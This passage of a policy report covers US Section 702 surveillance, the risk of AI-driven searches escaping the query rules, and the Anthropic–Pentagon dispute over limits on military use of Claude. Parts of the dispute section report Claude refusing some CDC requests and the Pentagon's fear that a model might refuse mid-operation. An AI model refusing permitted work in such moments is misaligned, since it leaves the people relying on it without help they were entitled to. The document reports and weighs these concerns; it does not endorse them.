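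Zazi came to light because he wrote to a target, and nobody had to search the database for an American. His case therefore supports the collection but provides little evidence about the value of the searches. In 2023 the board's majority wrote that it had received little justification for the FBI's searches about Americans. A 2026 report by the board's staff was more favourable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), which supports the programme, notes that the staff learned of several threats to lives and infrastructure that such searches had helped to stop. By then President Trump had fired the board's three Democrats, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). The staff may still be right, but outsiders cannot check cases that remain classified.

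Almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief contained Section 702 information in 2025. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), credits the programme with contributing to 95 per cent of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats. These figures show that the agencies rely heavily on the programme, but not how many attacks it prevented or whether a warrant requirement would have let any of them succeed.

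### Misuse and official counts

The FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches, according to an April 2022 court opinion cited in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, on the opinion blog Locke Step. The people searched for included racial-justice protesters, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

In 2024 Congress required FBI staff to write down a reason for each search about an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. It also banned most searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crimes. The FBI's count of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported another 7,724 search terms about Americans in 2025.

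To reach its figure, the FBI counts each phone number or address once, however often staff search for it, so an American with ten of them could be counted ten times. If staff run 50 searches as a batch and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. Of the 7,413 searches, 3,934 were about subjects of FBI investigations, and 786 were mainly meant to protect the person named, such as the likely victim of a cyberattack.

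The fact sheet puts the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.9 per cent. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found a similar rate of 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025, but could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

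### The court ruling on filtering tools

Both rates cover only searches the FBI recorded. On 17 March 2026, eight days before the date on the fact sheet, the surveillance court reportedly objected to tools that let analysts isolate an American's messages without recording a search.

The government has not published the ruling, and it missed a 13 September deadline to release the opinion or a summary. Lawmakers and congressional aides have confirmed that the court approved another year of collection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote on 26 October that the opinion documents "serious abuses". Both are Democrats, and Wyden has long criticised the programme, but Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, also said he had read the opinion and that it raised "serious concerns" about the FBI.

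The details come from newspapers that relied largely on anonymous sources. They reported that an analyst could call up a foreign target's messages and then filter them to show only those exchanged with one American. The agencies did not treat the filtering as a search, so the analyst needed no written reason or approval. The New York Times reported that the court did consider it a search and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department appealed, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026), citing the Times. The outcome is not public.

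According to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), the Justice Department had already told the court in February 2025 about uncounted FBI searches using one such filter, and the FBI switched it off the next month and later restored it with changes. The oversight board's staff reported that the FBI now records each use as a separate search. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, concludes from press reports that the FBI went on using a similar tool outside the rules, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The two accounts may describe different tools, and only the ruling could show whether they do.

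Unrecorded searches could make the true compliance rate much lower than the reported one. Suppose the FBI recorded 7,413 searches, of which 98.9 per cent followed the rules, and staff ran another 7,413 unrecorded searches using filters, without approval. The true rate would be about 49 per cent. The number of filter searches is hypothetical, because nobody has published the real one.

### Why a "query" is a weak limit on AI

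FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications from the database. The rules for queries about Americans are written for an analyst who enters someone's name or number and gets that person's messages.

An analyst using a language model would not need an American's name to find that person's messages. Suppose the analyst asks which contacts of 500 targets seem to be helping someone buy laboratory equipment. The model reads all the targets' messages and returns the names of six people, four of them American. The analyst has learned more about those four than a search for their phone numbers might have revealed, but on a narrow reading of the law has not searched for any American. A model could also score every conversation as it arrived and give analysts a list each morning, without anyone asking it a question.

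The public does not know whether agencies use language models on Section 702 data in this way. The law does not clearly forbid it, so one of the few obstacles might be a supplier's own ban on domestic surveillance. According to Common Dreams, more than two dozen advocacy groups wrote to Congress in November that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data.

If narrowing the results to one American's messages is a search, as the court reportedly reasoned, it should count as one whether it is done with a menu or a model. It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers the thousands of people whose messages the model processes but leaves out of its results. Congress could apply the limits to results as well as search terms, requiring a recorded reason and approval before software shows an analyst an American's identity or messages. It would also have to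 decide when an agency may run a model over the whole database, since the approval rule would not stop the model from processing everything in it.

### The lapse and the fight over renewal

Congress spent much of 2026 failing to agree on a renewal:

- April: The House rejected extensions of five years and 18 months. On the 29th it voted by 235 to 191 for three years, without a warrant requirement.
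- 5 June: The Senate voted by 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, which also banned a digital dollar.
- 11 June: The House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats had refused to support one while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence.
- 12 June: Section 702 expired.

Collection continued because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that they will expire on 17 March 2027. Agencies would then generally need a court order for each target whose communications they intercept in the United States.

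According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the new director, Jay Clayton, told Congress after the midterm elections that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might refuse to cooperate. That risk looks small before March because, according to the Congressional Research Service, companies keep their legal protection and the surveillance court can compel them to comply.

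Some supporters want to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The advocacy groups object that this would deny Congress a separate vote on a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants a deal before January because he expects the new Democratic majority to produce "a very different 702". President Trump has made his support depend on a bill about elections. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reports no decision since.

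### A warrant for searches about Americans

Reformers want agents to get court approval before searching for an American's messages. The House rejected this requirement in 2024 on a 212–212 vote. In January 2025, a federal judge in New York made public a ruling that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for the messages of Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident who had pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists, but she still allowed the evidence. The ACLU (2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case in April 2026.

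Opponents of a warrant requirement reply that the government collected the messages lawfully and should be free to look at them. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, told Congress that requiring a second approval would be a mistake in cases of terrorism or espionage, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Their better argument is that an agent who has just received a tip often lacks the evidence for a warrant and searches the database to find out whether the tip is worth pursuing. The victim of a cyberattack may also have done nothing that would justify a warrant.

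A warrant requirement would also strain the court. It issued 278 individual orders in 2025, and requiring a warrant for each of the FBI's 7,413 searches would add about 27 times that number. A compromise would let agents search freely but require a warrant to read what they find. The government's fact sheet suggests that about a third of searches return anything, so the court would receive roughly 2,500 applications a year, or fewer with exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent. That would be expensive but feasible with more judges and lawyers.

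A warrant would not guarantee accuracy. The FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, an adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, went before a judge and still contained 17 significant errors and omissions. But an inspector general could find those errors because agents had set out their claims in sworn documents, whereas a search through an unrecorded filter leaves no comparable record to check.

The proposal would not protect foreigners, who are the programme's only targets. Analysts could still search for a journalist in Islamabad, for example, without a judge's approval.

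### Buying data from brokers

A warrant rule for Section 702 would also leave agencies free to buy some information about Americans. Many phone apps send location data to advertising companies, and data brokers collect and resell it. The records usually carry an advertising ID instead of a name, but it is easy to identify the owner of a phone that is at the same address every night. The FBI buys such data, according to Mother Jones.

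In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. An agency could therefore buy the travel histories of millions of Americans and look for suspicious patterns, much as Skynet did in Pakistan, without using Section 702.

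In April 2024 the House passed a bill to ban most such purchases without a court order, but it never became law. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that the exceptions were too narrow and that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. Purchased records can also help an agency check a lead quickly or rule out a suspect without intercepting anyone's calls.

A ban on government purchases would still let China buy Americans' location data, which is a better reason to restrict data brokers than to exempt the FBI. Unlike an advertiser, the FBI can arrest the people whose data it buys. A narrower rule could let agencies buy data about foreigners but require a warrant to search it for information about an American. Agencies would then have to separate Americans' records from foreigners', which is difficult when the records don't include names.

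### European safeguards

The European Court of Human Rights starts with the collection of communications, while American reformers concentrate on searches of what has been collected. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court ruled that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must approve the operation at the outset, the state must assess at every stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise the operation and review it afterwards.

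Britain's system at the time failed because a minister instead of an independent body approved the interception, the applications did not list the categories of search terms, and staff could search for a specific person without prior internal approval. The court separately found that journalists' confidential material had too little protection.

This approach is better suited to AI because it covers every stage of the process, including automated sorting before anyone reads a message. It also protects more people, since the Strasbourg court confirmed in 2023 that people outside Britain could complain about interception carried out in Britain. However, its rules on searches for a named person are less strict than those American reformers want, because internal approval can be enough.

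Executive Order 14086 of 2022 gives foreigners some comparable protection. It requires US surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and it lets people in certain countries complain to a review body, but a president can revoke the order at any time.

The EU's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a company operates it. The Act can require accuracy tests, records and human oversight when a police force uses a program to assess suspects, but an intelligence service can use the same program without meeting those requirements. The service is still bound by national law and, in most of Europe, by the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, but neither necessarily requires it to measure how often the program is wrong.

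### Testing one AI search

A search is necessary if it serves a specific and legitimate purpose that a less intrusive method could not achieve. It is proportionate if the likely benefit justifies the harm.

Suppose an agency intercepts a message suggesting that a foreign target has a helper in the United States who is trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. A language model could search three groups of Americans for the helper. It would detect the helper 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag one innocent person in a thousand. All the figures are invented, and the helper is assumed to be in every group.

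| Whose messages the model reads | Number of Americans | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's contacts | 40 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Contacts of everyone in the target's group | 8,000 | 8 | 10% |
| Everyone in the database | 700,000 | 700 | 0.1% |

The agency should begin with the 40 contacts. It has already collected their messages with the target, and an analyst could read them without a model. Neither of the wider searches is necessary until someone has read those messages.

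If the helper is not among the 40, the second search could pass both tests. The agency has evidence of a particular plot, the disease could kill a very large number of people, and the intrusion consists of a model reading 8,000 people's messages and analysts then looking closely at about eight innocent people. The same search for someone evading import duties would be disproportionate. Arresting everyone the model flagged would also be disproportionate, because nine in ten would be innocent.

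The third search is much harder to justify, even though the possible death toll is the same, because the strength of the evidence for a plot matters as much as the number of people it could kill. Otherwise, an official could defend almost any search by saying it might prevent a million deaths. If the chance of a plot were only one in a million, the expected toll would be one death, and the agency would be reading 700,000 people's messages, perhaps every day, to prevent it.

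A judge who approved the second search could limit it to a few days and require the agency to delete the model's notes on people it did not flag. Encrypted matching could hide those people completely if the agency were comparing phone numbers, but a model has to read the text. The judge could also ask for a report on how many innocent people the model flagged. If it had flagged 80 instead of eight, the judge would have good reason to refuse the next request.

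## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's contract can forbid uses of AI that the law allows. Anthropic's terms for military use of its Claude models forbade mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a risk to national security. One American court has since ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

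### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let these agencies analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

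Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" in choosing and attacking targets. He supported foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

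The two limits were therefore narrow. They would apparently have let Claude rank targets for an officer to approve, as Maven did before the Minab strike, or advise a president during a nuclear crisis.

### From negotiation to court

- 3 January 2026: American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Al Jazeera reported that they used Claude in the operation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. What Claude did is not public.
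- 24 February: Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
- 27 February: President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
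- 3 March: Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.
- 27 August: Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and the wider bans, which she had suspended in March.
- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and no decision had followed by then.

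The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department, but other agencies may still use it. Yet the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Why the courts disagreed

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
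| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

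Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. Mondaq notes that the D.C. Circuit distinguished its own case from Lin's reading of Section 3252 rather than rejecting that reading. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the supplier's reasons do not matter under this reading.

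Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written FASCSA to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety limits. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also qualify as a supply chain risk.

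Henderson's worry is reasonable, because every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could probably use the majority's reading against any of them if it could argue that a refusal might disrupt its work. But Congress wrote "any person", and a defence system that fails during an attack does the same damage whether or not its supplier intended the failure.

The judges also stressed different facts. Lin found that Anthropic cannot view, alter or switch off a model running on Pentagon systems, and the government stopped arguing that it could. Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to train a later version to refuse requests. Both descriptions can be true. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but testing can miss rare refusals. If a model refused one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing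 it (1 − 0.9999^1000).

Any supplier's model could refuse an instruction in rare cases. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so that danger is a better argument for more testing than for excluding one company.

Lin had strong evidence on free speech. A memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the company's speech and its exclusion. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that view, since he threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the contract term. Perhaps the Pentagon acted because of the refusal and made the punishment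 harsher because of the criticism.

Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to criticise the government, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. It also leaves open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech, as Guariglia points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026).

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company. A company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something the public wants. In April, after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that military control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company"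 (quoted by MeriTalk).

The second argument is that a refusal could kill people. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared loss of life if Claude stopped cooperating during an operation, and that the court found the fear reasonable. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If missiles were approaching, officers might not have time to call.

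The evidence that Claude would refuse in combat is thin. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael has also described Anthropic's limits too broadly. In November he told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", but the court record shows that by the end of the talks Anthropic was insisting on only two restrictions.

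The appeal to elected officials also has a weakness, because Congress has not decided how much autonomy a weapon may have. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. A contract term permitting "any lawful use" therefore gives the Pentagon some power to decide what its own contracts allow.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei argues that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. His example is that agencies buy data without a warrant, and AI can combine records that each reveal little into a detailed picture of a person's life.

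Until recently, labor costs limited this kind of surveillance. Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to build a profile of one person from purchased records. Profiling 250 million people would then take a million analysts a full year. If a model could do the same work for a dollar per person, the total would be $250 million, which the Pentagon could easily afford. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a practice could become far more intrusive without any change in the law.

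On weapons, Amodei objects that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets by themselves. The nuclear simulations partly support this, since models gave contradictory answers when asked the same question again and behaved differently under a deadline. But the simulations did not involve aiming weapons, and soldiers make fatal mistakes too. A fair comparison would measure the error rates of a person and a model doing the same job, and neither side has published one.

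Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Better models would weaken his objection to these weapons but strengthen his objection to mass surveillance, because they could be used to infer more from the same records.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, terms that sound similar to Anthropic's limits. But the contract excerpts that OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes. They barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09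 does not require a person to approve each attack, that clause forbids much less than Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons.

After critics objected to the first version of its surveillance limit, OpenAI said it had added a ban on intentionally monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. This brought the limit closer to Anthropic's. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, and reportedly wrote the memo on the day the deal was announced, before OpenAI changed the terms.

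In February 2025, Google withdrew its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, so it had less to defend in a negotiation. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic raised. His January order covers all of them, whatever principles they publish. A supplier's limit restricts the Pentagon further only if it still applies to uses that the law or the Pentagon's policy permits.

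### What a contract can enforce

Anthropic would have had trouble discovering a breach of its terms. The version of Claude for national-security users records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the requests. It would have to learn of a breach from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press.

Michael said an Anthropic executive had, in a conversation with a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The California ruling does not name the operation, so it may or may not have been the raid in Venezuela. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael still counted the question against the company in his memo. Other suppliers may decide that it is safer not to question how the military uses their products.

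If Anthropic found a breach, it could withhold the next version of Claude or sue. A lawsuit would require evidence, and the government could try to keep that evidence out of court as a state secret, as it did in Bilal Abdul Kareem's case.

The Pentagon can also switch suppliers, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly did before Microsoft withdrew its services. If five companies could do the work and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). The military could also run an open-weight model without its developer's help. One company's refusal can still cause delay and expense, especially if its model is the best available. The Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic's refusal also made public a demand that officials might otherwise have settled in private.

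### What Congress could settle

The two courts decided only whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier that objected to the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, not whether the Pentagon may use AI for those purposes. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, the Pentagon can buy another company's model for the same uses.

A law could bind the Pentagon whichever AI model it used. Congress could define mass surveillance to include profiles that AI builds from purchased data, and specify which weapons need a person's approval for each attack. It could also give inspectors access to classified records of how the military uses AI, since suppliers can't see those records. If Congress agrees with Henderson, it could amend FASCSA to require hostile intent.

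In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. Another Senate bill would deal with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Incident reports could help Congress learn how often military AI fails, but suppliers can report only what the Pentagon lets them see. The new Democratic majority in the House may be more willing to consider limits on military AI, though President Trump could veto them.
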